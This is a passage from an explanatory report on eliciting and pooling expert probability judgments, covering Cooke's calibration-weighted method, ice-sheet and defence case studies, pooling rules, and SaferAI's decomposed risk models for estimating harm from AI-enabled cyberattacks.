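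General-knowledge questions are unsuitable for scoring experts. Cooke and Goossens report that experts' performance on almanac questions, like those Dalkey gave his students, does not predict their performance in their own field. The questions shouldn't test memory either, because experts need to reason under uncertainty as they do on the questions of interest. If an analyst can't find suitable questions, which is a real possibility for AI misuse, Cooke and Goossens advise against using performance weighting in that study.

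Early guidance recommended eight to ten calibration questions. Hanea and Nane now suggest at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 questions of interest. They acknowledge that this number comes from experience and not from research on how quickly experts tire.

The method also needs a trained analyst, because subject specialists are often new to quantiles. For example, an expert whose median estimate is that one of ten coral reefs will become diseased might give zero as the 5% quantile, since it is the only lower whole number. But that would imply a 5% chance of fewer than zero diseased reefs. The analyst has to notice such problems, explain them and sometimes adjust the numbers slightly. The analyst also chooses the background measure, using a logarithmic one when answers span more than about four orders of magnitude, and should test the questions on one or two specialists.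 Those specialists can't then join the panel, which is a drawback in a small field.

### Where the scores are fragile

Ten questions can't reliably separate good experts from mediocre ones. An expert whose 90% intervals contain the truth only 70% of the time has a 38% chance of missing no more than two out of ten, and could then score as high as 0.83, the maximum with ten questions. A score of 1 requires at least 20 questions. Hanea and Nane's simulations show that the chi-square curve fits poorly with ten questions, though it fits well with 100, more than any panel could answer. An analyst has to adjust for question count before comparing scores from panels with different numbers of questions.

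The formula also assumes that true answers fall into the intervals independently. Cooke presents this as a requirement on the expert. An expert who saw that her first few intervals had missed might widen the rest, and he argues that a decision maker would prefer one who doesn't need to learn during the test. This is a reasonable argument about learning, but it doesn't address dependence that arises because the questions share a cause.

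In the office-rent study, the 16 calibration questions were about rents in four Dutch cities over four quarters. An expert who misjudged the national market could have been wrong about most of them for that one reason, but the formula would count this as up to 16 separate mistakes. When the experts were weighted equally, only four of the 16 true rents were above the panel's median, and the panel scored a poor 0.056. Its medians were still slightly closer to the true rents than those of the manager who received all the weight.

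Dependence between experts causes a different problem. In the Australian defence study, three experts tied for the highest possible statistical accuracy on 13 questions. The optimised combination of all three did worse than any of them individually, and removing one particular expert restored the score. Hanea and Nane suspect that correlation between the experts' answers caused this but can't say exactly what kind of correlation.

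A p-value is harder to defend as a measure of how well calibrated an expert is. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who give identical 90% intervals on ten questions and differ only in four medians, which the first expert gets exactly right. A true answer equal to the median counts as falling in the interval below it, so the shares of true answers in this expert's four intervals are 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. This expert scores 0.39, while the other, whose four medians were wrong, scores 0.83.

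Luck alone can produce large differences in scores too. With many questions, a perfectly calibrated expert is about equally likely to get any score between 0 and 1. The scores of two such experts would therefore differ by a factor of two or more about half the time, and by a factor of ten or more about a tenth of the time. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above a threshold such as 0.05 as good and ignoring fine differences. But the weight formula includes those differences, so it can give one good expert several times the influence of another by chance.

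### Ice sheets and sea level

The method is well suited to melting ice sheets because computer models of them are unreliable, satellite records cover only about 25 years, and coastal planners can't wait for better science. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) brought together 22 specialists in two-day workshops in Washington and near London. The experts estimated snow accumulation, meltwater runoff and ice discharge into the sea for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. Their estimates covered four dates up to 2300, under warming of 2 °C and of 5 °C by 2100. They discussed the questions as a group but answered privately, and few changed their answers after seeing preliminary results on the second day.

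The experts also answered 16 calibration questions. A sample question, from an earlier panel, asked how much ice Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps had gained or lost on average in 2009–10. The analysts discarded two experts' answers because one had interpreted the three processes differently from everyone else and the other had misread the baseline. The *Supplementary Information for Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise* lists the scores of the remaining 20, including these six:

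| Expert | Statistical accuracy | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.40 | 1.32 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 28% |
| 8 | 0.15 | 1.28 | 11% |
| 6 | 0.026 | 1.68 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.004 | 1.96 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.000007 | 2.44 | 0 |

Expert 1 was the most informative of all 20 experts on the calibration questions but among the least accurate. Expert 14 received slightly more weight than expert 3 despite lower statistical accuracy, because their accuracy scores were close enough for expert 14's higher information score to make up the difference.

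The optimal cutoff was 0.399, which would have left only experts 3 and 14. Bamber and colleagues chose 0.01 instead, which kept six experts from the American workshop and two from the European one. Keeping eight experts instead of two lowered the combined score only slightly, from 0.491 to 0.480.

The cutoff, which excluded experts who had done very badly on the test, affected the estimate much more than the exact weights did. For 5 °C of warming, equal weighting of all 20 experts gave an average ice-sheet contribution of 86 cm by 2100. Dropping the 12 experts below the cutoff lowered this to 63 cm, and weighting the other eight by their scores lowered it further to 59 cm. So the fine differences between p-values, which are doubtful, had little effect here.

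Excluded experts can still affect the scores, because their quantiles help set the intrinsic range. Removing expert 25, who had no weight, lowered the combination's statistical accuracy from 0.63 to 0.37. Removing one calibration question at a time gave values between 0.29 and 0.66. These changes are large, but every value is well above 0.05.

The published figures are slightly higher than these averages because they add the rate of ice loss already under way in 2000–2010. With 2 °C of warming, the median contribution by 2100 is 26 cm and the 95% quantile is 81 cm. With 5 °C, these figures are 51 cm and 178 cm. After adding other causes, such as the expansion of warming seawater, Bamber and colleagues found a total rise of more than 2 metres by 2100 plausible in the hotter scenario.

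The high end depends partly on whether several processes reach extreme values together, so the experts also estimated how likely one process was to exceed its 95% quantile if another did. This probability would be 5% if the two were independent, but some experts put it as high as 80%. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024) reanalysed these answers for the hotter scenario in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*. They estimated the probability of more than 2 metres of sea-level rise from the ice sheets alone by 2100 at 1% when they treated the processes as independent and 4.8% when they included the dependence.

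In their reanalysis, the two most influential experts also differed widely on the hotter scenario in 2100, with an average of 79 cm for expert 3 and 43 cm for expert 14. Both had done well on the calibration questions, but those questions offered no way to tell which estimate was closer to the truth.

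## How overconfident experts are and whether weighting helps

Hemming and colleagues tested Australian defence specialists and found that the typical specialist's 90% intervals contained the true value 5 times out of 14 (36%).

Australia's Department of Defence wanted to know how many aircraft it would lose from a fleet of a type it had never flown. Other countries had loss records, so the organisers asked how Australian losses would differ because of factors such as weather or inexperienced crews. They mixed 15 calibration questions with 17 questions of interest and emailed them to a group ranging from new graduates to principal engineers. Twenty people answered, met in two-day workshops and revised their answers.

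The main results include only nine of the 20 participants, because the other 11 had looked up or already knew at least one answer. Some of those 11 had mistaken a list of forbidden links for recommended reading. The organisers dropped a duplicate question, which left 14 questions. With so few people, the 36% is a rough estimate, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval, 71%, is well below 90%.

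Averaging corrected most of the experts' overconfidence. The intervals from an equal-weighted average of the nine experts' first-round distributions contained 13 of the 14 true values, more than any single expert's did. But they were also wider, covering 63% of the range of the panel's answers, about twice as much as a typical expert's.

Discussion helped the individual experts more than it helped their combined estimate. Eight of the nine experts improved, typically capturing two or three more true values in their intervals, but the equally weighted average still captured 13. Performance weighting narrowed the first-round average's intervals by 8% to 18% of the range without losing a true value. After the discussion, this advantage was less clear, and two of the four weighting schemes scored below equal weighting.

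The same overconfidence appears in other fields. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) collected 49 studies done since 2006, on subjects including volcanoes, bioterror agents, air traffic control, antibiotic resistance and political violence. Only 133 of the 516 experts (26%) had a statistical accuracy of at least 0.05, a threshold that about 95% of perfectly calibrated experts would meet.

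The test is not strict, since an expert can miss four of ten true values and still pass. The 74% who failed were not all overconfident, because some experts fail for other reasons, such as overestimating everything. On most panels one or two members passed, and the best and worst members' scores usually differed by a factor of 10,000 or more.

The volunteers who predicted conditions on the Great Barrier Reef did somewhat better. When Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) rescored their answers with Cooke's method in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, 23 of the 58 passed. Inviting more eminent people is unlikely to help. Experience and self-rated expertise did not predict performance in the defence study either, and Cooke writes in the magazine Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status. Specialists in AI misuse get less feedback on their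 judgments than volcanologists do, so there is little reason to expect them to be better calibrated.

### What pooling does to disagreement

If single experts are this unreliable, the result depends heavily on how the analyst combines their estimates. For the two experts with 90% intervals of 10 to 20 and 70 to 80, averaging the quantiles gave 40 to 50, a range both consider unlikely. Averaging their distributions, known as linear pooling, gives about 11 to 79, with nearly all the probability near the two ends.

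The formula for averaging quantiles explains why. If F⁻¹(r) is the value below which the first expert puts a probability of r, and G⁻¹(r) is the same for the second expert, the combined quantile is:

H⁻¹(r) = ½ [F⁻¹(r) + G⁻¹(r)]

The width of the combined interval (its 95% quantile minus its 5% quantile) is the average of the experts' widths, here 10. The combined interval is therefore no wider when the experts' intervals are far apart than when they are close together.

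The invented panel of Anna, Ben and Chloe shows how much this can matter. The table uses their best guesses as medians and spreads their probability evenly between quantiles, as Cooke's method does.

| | Averaging quantiles | Linear pooling |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 27 to 51, median 39 | about 19 to 75, median 33 |
| After discussion | 20 to 43, median 30 | about 19 to 46, median 30 |

In the first round, Ben's best guess was 60, which lies outside the interval from averaging quantiles. Someone who saw only that interval would not know that the panel was split. After Ben corrected his misreading, the two rules gave nearly the same answer.

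Averaging quantiles is easy to do by hand and is therefore defensible when experts broadly agree. Linear pooling is safer when they disagree, because it keeps the disagreement visible. It also widens the intervals, which helps when the experts' own intervals are too narrow. If every expert were already well calibrated, linear pooling would usually make the panel look less certain than it should. Agreement makes the choice of rule less important, but *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) found that it did not predict how well past panels performed.

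The data favour linear pooling over averaging quantiles. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that averaging quantiles failed the 0.05 test of statistical accuracy in 18 of 33 studies and scored below 0.001 in nine of those. In the reef study, where IDEA's developers had originally averaged quantiles, the typical group's 90% intervals contained 77% of the true values with that rule and 85% with linear pooling. However, linear pooling also produced much wider intervals, which covered 42% of the range of answers instead of 25%.

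Linear pooling can also improve the best guess. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a panel of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of the linear pool was close to 200. A few very high guesses can raise an average a lot, but they affect the median of a pooled distribution much less.

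Large errors of this kind are common enough to undermine the usual case for averaging best guesses. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that an average of point forecasts may never converge as the panel grows, and that adding experts can make it worse. When experts give distributions instead, a larger and more diverse panel helps. An analyst who has only best guesses could average their mean and median, a heuristic from *Fat Tails in Human Judgment*. For the first-round guesses of 30, 60 and 27, this gives 34.5 instead of 39.

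Very large panels may be unnecessary. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2026) found in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* that most of the benefit of combining economists' forecasts of growth and inflation came from the first five to ten forecasters.

### Pooling single probabilities

Many questions about AI risk ask for the probability of one event, so there are no quantiles to average. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a major attack at 1% and another at 30%. The arithmetic mean is 15.5%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

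pooled odds = √(0.01/0.99 × 0.30/0.70) = 0.066

This is a probability of about 6%. For an attack that would cost $1 billion, the expected loss is $155 million under the first rule and about $62 million under the second. The choice of rule can change the estimate more than the experts' discussion does.

The arithmetic mean is defensible when the experts disagree about how the world works and the analyst thinks each is equally likely to be right. If one expert says 1% and the other says 30%, each figure has a 50% chance of being the true probability, so the overall probability is 15.5%. The geometric mean makes more sense when the experts have seen the same evidence and their odds differ because of random errors, which are as likely to double the odds as to halve them.

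The geometric mean also handles new evidence more consistently. Suppose a model passes a test, and both experts agree that this makes the odds of an attack four times higher. Their probabilities rise to about 4% and 63%. The geometric mean of the new odds gives 21%, and so does multiplying the old pooled odds by four. With the arithmetic mean, updating first gives 34%, while averaging first gives 42%.

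One very low estimate can dominate a geometric average. If the first expert had said 0.01% instead of 1%, the geometric result would fall from 6% to 0.7%, while the arithmetic mean would barely change. A single estimate of zero makes the geometric result zero, whatever the other experts say. This is a serious drawback for rare disasters, since people find it hard to tell 1% from 0.01%. An analyst who uses the rule should at least show the result without the lowest estimate.

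Neither rule works if the experts have independent evidence. Suppose two experts start from a baseline of 1% and each raises their estimate to 10% for unrelated reasons. Both kinds of average give 10%. But each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 11, so together they should multiply them by 121, which gives 55%. An analyst needs to know why the experts gave their numbers to choose a sensible pooling rule, which is a good reason to record their reasoning.

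### Performance weighting against equal weighting

Analysts who use linear pooling still have to choose the weights. According to Hemming and colleagues' reef paper, performance weighting had a higher combined score than equal weighting in 76 of 78 studies, but the scores came from the same questions used to set the weights. This is a weak test because an expert who is lucky on ten calibration questions receives a high weight, and the same luck then raises the panel's score on those questions.

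A fairer test uses some questions to set the weights and others to score the result. According to Colson and Cooke, Robert Clemen first raised this objection in 2008. He removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and scored the panel's prediction for the missing question. Performance weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later used the same approach in two analyses. They found a significant advantage for performance weighting in the first, which covered 28 studies, but not in the second, which covered 40.

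Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. In his example, two experts predict coin tosses, one giving heads a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, a rule that weights them by how well they predicted the tosses gives them equal weight, so the panel's probability of heads is 0.5. If one tail is removed, the first expert appears to have done better and gets four times the weight of the second. This lowers the panel's probability of tails to 0.32 just when it has to predict the missing tail. Removing a head lowers the probability of heads in the same way. Over ten tosses, this makes the panel's predictions look about 100 times less likely to be right than they should.

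The bias is real, but the example also counts against the method. If one toss can change the relative weights by a factor of four, the weights depend heavily on which questions the analyst happened to ask.

Colson and Cooke used 80% of each study's calibration questions to set the experts' weights and the other 20% to test them, repeating this for every possible split. A study with ten calibration questions has 45 such splits, each with two test questions. Performance weighting had a higher combined score than equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this strong would occur about one time in 1,000. When Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies, performance weighting scored higher in 42.

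These wins came from narrower intervals, not better calibration. In the 33 studies, performance weighting had about twice the information score of equal weighting but only about 75% of equal weighting's statistical accuracy. In the 49 studies, average statistical accuracy was 0.43 with performance weighting and 0.54 with equal weighting. Cooke and colleagues consider this a modest loss of accuracy for a substantial gain in information.

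The penalty may be larger than it looks, because a test with two questions is lenient on overconfidence. By Cooke's formula, a perfectly calibrated panel would average about 0.56 on such a test. A panel whose 90% intervals contained the truth only three times in four would still average about 0.44, provided its medians were not too high or too low overall. The published averages are roughly what we would expect if equal weighting were well calibrated and performance weighting somewhat overconfident. Colson and Cooke argue that the small test affects both methods equally, but a lenient test favours whichever method gives narrower intervals.

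One of the 26 wins, from a study of grants to enrol children in health insurance in Nebraska, illustrates the problem. Performance weighting gave all the weight to one of four experts. On the full set of ten questions, that expert had a statistical accuracy of 0.03, which fails the basic test, and a combined score of 0.05, compared with 0.26 for equal weighting. Yet on the two-question tests, performance weighting scored 73% higher than equal weighting.

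Larger test sets give a weaker result in the same direction. With half the questions in each set, performance weighting won in 22 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time. Colson and Cooke attribute the drop to less reliable weights, since half the questions are too few to identify the best experts. On their index that averages over all sizes of test set, performance weighting won in 23 of the 33 studies, and in 54 of 73 when they added 40 older ones. That many wins would almost never happen by chance. There is therefore good evidence that performance weighting usually raises the combined score, but a decision maker who mainly wants to avoid surprises might reasonably prefer equal weighting.

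### What the 65% improvement means

Cooke and colleagues also compared how close each method's best guesses came to the truth, which is a useful check because the classical model doesn't reward accurate medians. They report that performance weighting was a 65% improvement over a plain average of the experts' medians, and that equal weighting of the experts' distributions was a 46% improvement over the same average.

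On 570 questions, the benchmark's error was typically 1.65 times that of performance weighting and 1.46 times that of equally weighted linear pooling. Performance weighting therefore reduced the error by 39%, not 65%, and equal weighting reduced it by 32%. Performance weighting had an error about 12% smaller than equal weighting.

| Method | Benchmark's error divided by this method's error | Reduction in error |
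|---|---|---|
| Average of medians (benchmark) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Linear pooling, equal weighting | 1.46 | 32% |
| Linear pooling, performance weighting | 1.65 | 39% |

Most of the gain came from asking experts for distributions and pooling them, which requires no calibration questions. Even the remaining 12% may be an overestimate, because Cooke and colleagues appear to have measured the errors on the same questions they used to set the weights. But they also excluded ten questions on which the performance-weighted median was exactly right, since the error ratio would have been infinite, and this slightly understates the benefit of performance weighting. The difference is similarly small in a simpler count, where performance weighting came within 10% of the true value on 94 of 569 questions and equal weighting on 81.

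A team led by Justin Eggstaff tested experts' best guesses out of sample, using nearly every possible split of the questions in 62 studies. According to Colson and Cooke, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions. These predictions are not independent, because they reuse the same few hundred questions many times, but the result still supports Cooke's weighting on a measure he didn't design it to optimise.

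### Skill or luck

Performance weighting can only help if some experts are consistently better than others. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers within each panel 1,000 times. In each shuffle, they created imaginary experts and, for each question, gave each one the answer of a randomly chosen panel member. If differences between experts were due only to luck, the real panels would look like the shuffled ones.

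In 20 of 49 studies, the real panel's average statistical accuracy was above the 95th percentile of its shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce that result in only two or three studies. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the luck hypothesis might hold in about a fifth of the panels.

They conclude that this undermines equal weighting, which they think assumes that experts do not differ in skill. That goes too far, because an analyst can accept that some experts are better and still use equal weighting, since ten questions may not be enough to identify them. The test also covers only calibration questions, so it can't show that an expert who is good at estimating last year's software flaws will be good at predicting what criminals will do with a new model.

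### One expert with all the weight

Performance weighting often relies on one expert. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the optimised item weights gave the same scores as the best expert alone. Critics find it odd to assemble a panel and then ignore almost everyone on it. An organiser may also struggle to defend such a result to the public or to the other experts.

Cooke replies that panels where one expert gets all the weight tend to benefit most from performance weighting. In the 49 studies, the combined score with performance weighting was typically 2.0 times that of equal weighting when one expert had all the weight, and 1.4 times when several shared it. The gain depends most on how good the best expert is. The typical ratio was 2.1 when that expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5 and 1.2 otherwise, so an analyst whose best expert is mediocre has little to gain.

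The objection that the choice of expert is unstable is harder to answer. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights in the ice-sheet study using every possible set of 13 of its 16 calibration questions. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0% to 100%. Changing which three questions were left out could therefore move all the weight from one expert to another. Cooke and colleagues accept that their tests support the method in general and not any particular set of weights. This instability makes Bamber and colleagues' decision to keep eight experts in that study look sensible, even though it slightly lowered the score.

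Small panels raise a similar worry. Each of the 33 studies had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. Colson and Cooke found that neither number predicted how well performance weighting did out of sample. That is somewhat reassuring, although 33 studies are too few to detect a relationship unless it is fairly strong.

### Costs and the lack of a guarantee

In the reef study, performance weighting was about as well calibrated as equally weighted linear pooling, and its intervals were narrower by about 10% of the range of answers. In some groups, though, the optimised weights produced less accurate best guesses than the median participant's. Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weighting is not guaranteed to improve results, and that decision makers must judge whether it is worth the extra effort.

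A study of surgical procedures in San Diego shows that scores on the questions used to set the weights can be misleading. On those questions, performance weighting scored 0.61 and equal weighting 0.36. On held-out questions, performance weighting scored lower than equal weighting at every size of test set, and less than half as much with the usual 80% split. Colson and Cooke suggest that analysts compare the two methods on held-out questions for their own panels, and consider equal weighting if performance weighting scores higher only on the questions that set the weights.

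In the defence study, staff spent a lot of time writing calibration questions, which also took up space they could have used for questions of interest. Cooke and colleagues reply that most of the work in any good study goes into writing clear questions, and that online meetings have made interviews much cheaper. They see the shortage of qualified analysts as the bigger obstacle, since the analyst has to explain the method well enough for officials to defend it to their superiors.

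Calibration questions are useful even if the analyst weights all experts equally, because they show whether the panel's intervals can be trusted. If nobody can write suitable questions, the analyst can still ask the experts for distributions and pool them with equal weights, but will have no direct evidence of how far to trust the result.

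## Combining judgments about single steps into an estimate of harm

Pooling rules combine several experts' answers to one question, but estimating harm requires answers to many questions. Building working malware is only one step in an attack, and the harm also depends on how many groups try, how often they try and what a successful attack costs. A risk model breaks a scenario of harm into steps and quantities that experts can estimate one by one.

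SaferAI, a research organisation, has published a detailed method for building such models in a methodology paper by Murray and colleagues. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

### From a scenario to a figure

Analysts start by choosing a scenario, which consists of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The categories in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations, so SaferAI kept a few that were realistic, common in the past and likely to get worse with AI. One is a ransomware attack on a small company, in which criminals steal and encrypt the victim's files and demand payment.

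The analysts then split the scenario into four factors:

expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

SaferAI splits the probability of success further, into a probability for each step an attacker must complete, such as entering the network, running malicious code and gaining administrator rights. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 aims. SaferAI includes a step only if failing at it would stop the attack.

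Next, the analysts estimate a baseline for every factor from incident data and case studies, and a specialist reviews the figures. To test the review, they falsified three of the 12 probabilities in one scenario, for example by raising the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 85%. The reviewer objected to all three. He knew that some values might be false, which made the test easier than an ordinary review, but the result suggests that a specialist can spot a badly wrong figure.

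For each factor, the analysts also choose an indicator, a test whose results might show how much AI changes that factor. They used Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. Experts assume that a given task is the hardest one the AI model can reliably solve, and estimate the factor for attackers who have that model. They repeat this for about five tasks, which gives points on a curve that the analysts can use to estimate the factor at other scores. The analysts then combine all the factors in a simulation.

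For example, suppose that 200 groups each make ten attempts a year, that an attempt has five steps with a 60% chance of success each, and that a successful attack costs $500,000. The expected annual harm is:

200 × 10 × 0.6⁵ × $500,000 = $78 million

### Required steps, alternative routes and uncertain quantities

When an attacker needs every step, the probability of success is a product:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

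The vertical bar means "given that". Each probability after the first is conditional on success at all the earlier steps.

Some steps have alternative routes. An attacker might get into a network by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. If either is enough and the attacker can try both, the rule is:

P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

If an attacker can try two routes, with chances of success of 0.4 and 0.3, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58. This assumes that the routes are independent. If both tend to fail against the same well-defended companies, the true figure is closer to 0.4. If the attacker can try only one route, perhaps because a failure would alert the victim, the chance of success is the average of the two, weighted by how often attackers choose each route. This is 0.35 if they choose both equally often.

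Experts give a range as well as a best guess, so the analysts turn each answer into a distribution. For probabilities they use a beta distribution, a flexible curve confined between 0 and 1. For the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, they use a PERT distribution, which has a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b. Its mean is:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If damage per attack has a minimum of $100,000, a most likely value of $300,000 and a maximum of $2 million, the mean is $550,000. The mean is nearly twice the most likely value because damage can be up to $1.7 million above that value but at most $200,000 below it. Multiplying experts' best guesses would therefore understate the expected harm. The software sets the minimum and maximum so that the curve fits the expert's stated interval, so they differ from the limits she gave.

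The computer draws a value for each factor, multiplies them, and repeats this many times. The results form a distribution for annual harm.

### Why the computer samples one expert at a time

Each round of the simulation picks one expert at random and takes every factor from that expert's answers, because some experts give consistently higher estimates than others. Suppose one expert gives each of the five steps a 0.8 chance of success, which implies that 33% of attempts succeed, and another gives each a 0.4 chance, which implies 1%. Sampling whole experts gives an average of 17%, and the distribution of results still shows both estimates.

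If the computer picked a new expert for every step, most rounds would mix high and low answers. The average would fall to 7.8%, as if both experts had said 0.6, and each expert's actual view would appear in only one round in 32. Using one expert's answers for each whole round, and choosing each expert equally often, is equivalent to linear pooling of the experts' totals with equal weights.

### How small errors grow

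Multiplying probabilities turns a modest error into a large one if the error is in the same direction at every step. Five steps with a probability of 0.6 each give 0.078, while five at 0.7 give 0.168. An expert whose probabilities are all ten percentage points too high therefore raises the estimate in the example from $78 million to $168 million. If each probability were equally likely to be ten points too high or too low, the errors would partly cancel, and the result would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.5.

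Errors of ten percentage points are easy to make. In the falsification test, the reviewer suggested 60% for a step that the analysts had originally put at 50%. The errors are also likely to go in the same direction, because an expert who overrates AI's usefulness to criminals will probably do so at every step.

The same arithmetic applies to real uplift. If AI raises the probability of success at each of the five steps from 0.6 to 0.7, the number of successful attacks more than doubles. If it instead makes one step certain and leaves the others at 0.6, the number rises by only 67%. Small gains at several steps can therefore do more harm than a large gain at one, which is hard to see when testers assess each ability separately.

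The ratio of estimated harm with AI to estimated harm without it is more reliable than either dollar total, because if experts overstate every step by the same proportion in both cases, the error cancels. However, SaferAI's baseline comes from incident data and its uplift estimates come from a panel, so the errors may not cancel. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and consider the models more useful for comparisons.

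### Steps that depend on each other

Suppose half of the target companies have weak defences, where each step of a five-step attack succeeds 80% of the time, and half have strong ones, where each step succeeds 40% of the time. The whole attack then succeeds 17% of the time. An expert might reasonably say that a typical step succeeds 60% of the time, but multiplying that across the five steps gives only 7.8%. This is too low because attackers who get through the early steps are mostly inside weakly defended companies. The chance of success at each step, given success at all the earlier ones, therefore rises from 60% at the first step to 67%, 72%, 76% and 78% at the next four.

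Few experts will make these adjustments without help. SaferAI asks them to assume success at the previous step only. That is enough if an attacker must complete all the earlier steps to reach that one, but the steps in the cyber models don't always follow the order of the attack. An expert who considered only one earlier success would answer 0.67 for each of the last four steps, giving an overall estimate of 12%.

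The four main factors also depend on each other. If attacks succeed more often, more criminals will probably attempt them. Suppose 100 groups make one attempt each with a 5% success rate if AI turns out to be less useful, and 300 groups do so with a 15% success rate if it turns out to be more useful. If the two cases are equally likely, the expected number of successes is 25, but multiplying the average number of groups by the average success rate gives only 20. SaferAI acknowledges in its methodology paper that it does not measure this link. Analysts could add it, or a shared cause such as the attackers' skill, but each addition would give experts another quantity to estimate.

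### Routes nobody listed

No list of routes to harm is complete. Analysts often allow for this with a "leak" term, a small probability that attackers succeed by an unlisted route. Adding a leak of 0.1 to the two routes into a network raises the chance of getting in from 0.58 to 0.62. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, which makes their estimates too low if their probabilities for the listed routes are right.

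Asking experts to estimate an "other" category is not a reliable fix. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* found that people's probabilities are biased towards equal shares for whatever possibilities the analyst lists. Naming four routes instead of two would therefore pull the estimate for "other" towards a fifth instead of a third, even though the attackers' options haven't changed.

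The models also leave out whole scenarios. SaferAI favoured attacks that were common in the past, so new kinds of attack that AI makes possible may be missing, and adding up the nine models would not give the total risk from cybercrime. But SaferAI also assumed that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI and that defenders don't improve, which makes the estimates too high. It is therefore unclear whether the totals are too high or too low.

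### What expected harm leaves out

Very different risks can have the same expected harm, because expected harm is an average. Attacks that cost $100 million every year have the same expected annual harm as a 1% chance each year of an attack that costs $10 billion, but a government would prepare for them differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) nevertheless recommends basing misuse thresholds on expected harm. It applies SaferAI's method to cyberattacks and biological weapons, but finds the evidence on biological weapons too weak to support a numerical estimate.

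The distribution from SaferAI's simulation shows how unsure the experts are about average annual harm, not how much harm a bad year could bring. If its 95% quantile is $400 million, the experts see a 5% chance that the average is higher than that, which is different from a 5% chance of losing more than $400 million next year. The difference is small for common attacks and large for rare ones. Murray and colleagues want their method to support claims about the probability that annual damage exceeds a given amount. To do that, they would also need to simulate random variation between years, an extension they mention but leave out.

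Rare disasters can also dominate the average. If 999 attacks in 1,000 cost $300,000 each and the other costs $1 billion, the average is $1.3 million, and more than three-quarters of it comes from one attack. An expert who pictures a typical attack will overlook this extreme loss, and any PERT distribution with a maximum of a few million dollars will exclude it. The methodology paper recommends modelling such losses separately.

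### Whether to ask about total harm instead

Critics of the method would rather fully describe an AI model to experts and ask them directly how much annual harm it will cause. Saeri and colleagues asked direct questions about harm in their Delphi study, though not about a particular AI model. A specialist who answers directly can consider everything known about the AI, not just the hardest test task it can solve, and can allow for effects that the formula omits. Profitable attacks attract more criminals, victims spend more on defence after heavy losses, and software companies can use the same AI to find and fix their own flaws. Critics think that leaving out such large considerations reduces accuracy more than careful estimates of single steps can improve it.

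They also distrust the agreement that narrow questions produce. If experts agree about every step but would disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine. The analyst then settles the most important question by choosing a formula, which makes the result look more certain than the experts are.

The method's developers reply that if experts are asked directly about total harm, they still have to model it, but in their heads, where nobody can check the work. Experts interpret even narrow questions differently, and two people asked about total harm may picture very different attackers and victims. Narrow questions make it easier to tell a real disagreement from a misunderstanding.

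A risk model also shows where the harm comes from, which helps defenders decide what to fix. Because the factors multiply, analysts can use logarithms to divide an increase in harm between them. If AI raises the number of attackers by 50% and doubles their success rate, harm triples. The extra attackers account for ln(1.5)/ln(3), or 37%, of the increase, and the higher success rate accounts for the other 63%.

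The developers concede that combining the answers may lose whatever accuracy the narrow questions gain. They would like to check the risk model against direct estimates but have not had the time or money. The check would be worthwhile even if neither method is clearly better, because a large gap between the two answers would suggest that the model omits something the experts consider important.

### Experiments on splitting questions

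In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) randomly assigned 280 people to estimate quantities either directly or by estimating parts that multiply to give the total. The table shows the factor by which a typical answer was wrong for five of the ten quantities.

| Quantity | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat production in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
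| Circulation of the magazine TV Guide | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures | 10 | 20 |
| Annual immigrants to the US from Argentina | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting the question improved accuracy for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, but reduced it for three of the four smaller ones. MacGregor and Armstrong argue that splitting works when the total is hard to estimate, the parts are easier to estimate, and the errors in the parts don't run in the same direction. When people estimated the number of Argentine immigrants, they disagreed about the parts as much as about the total.

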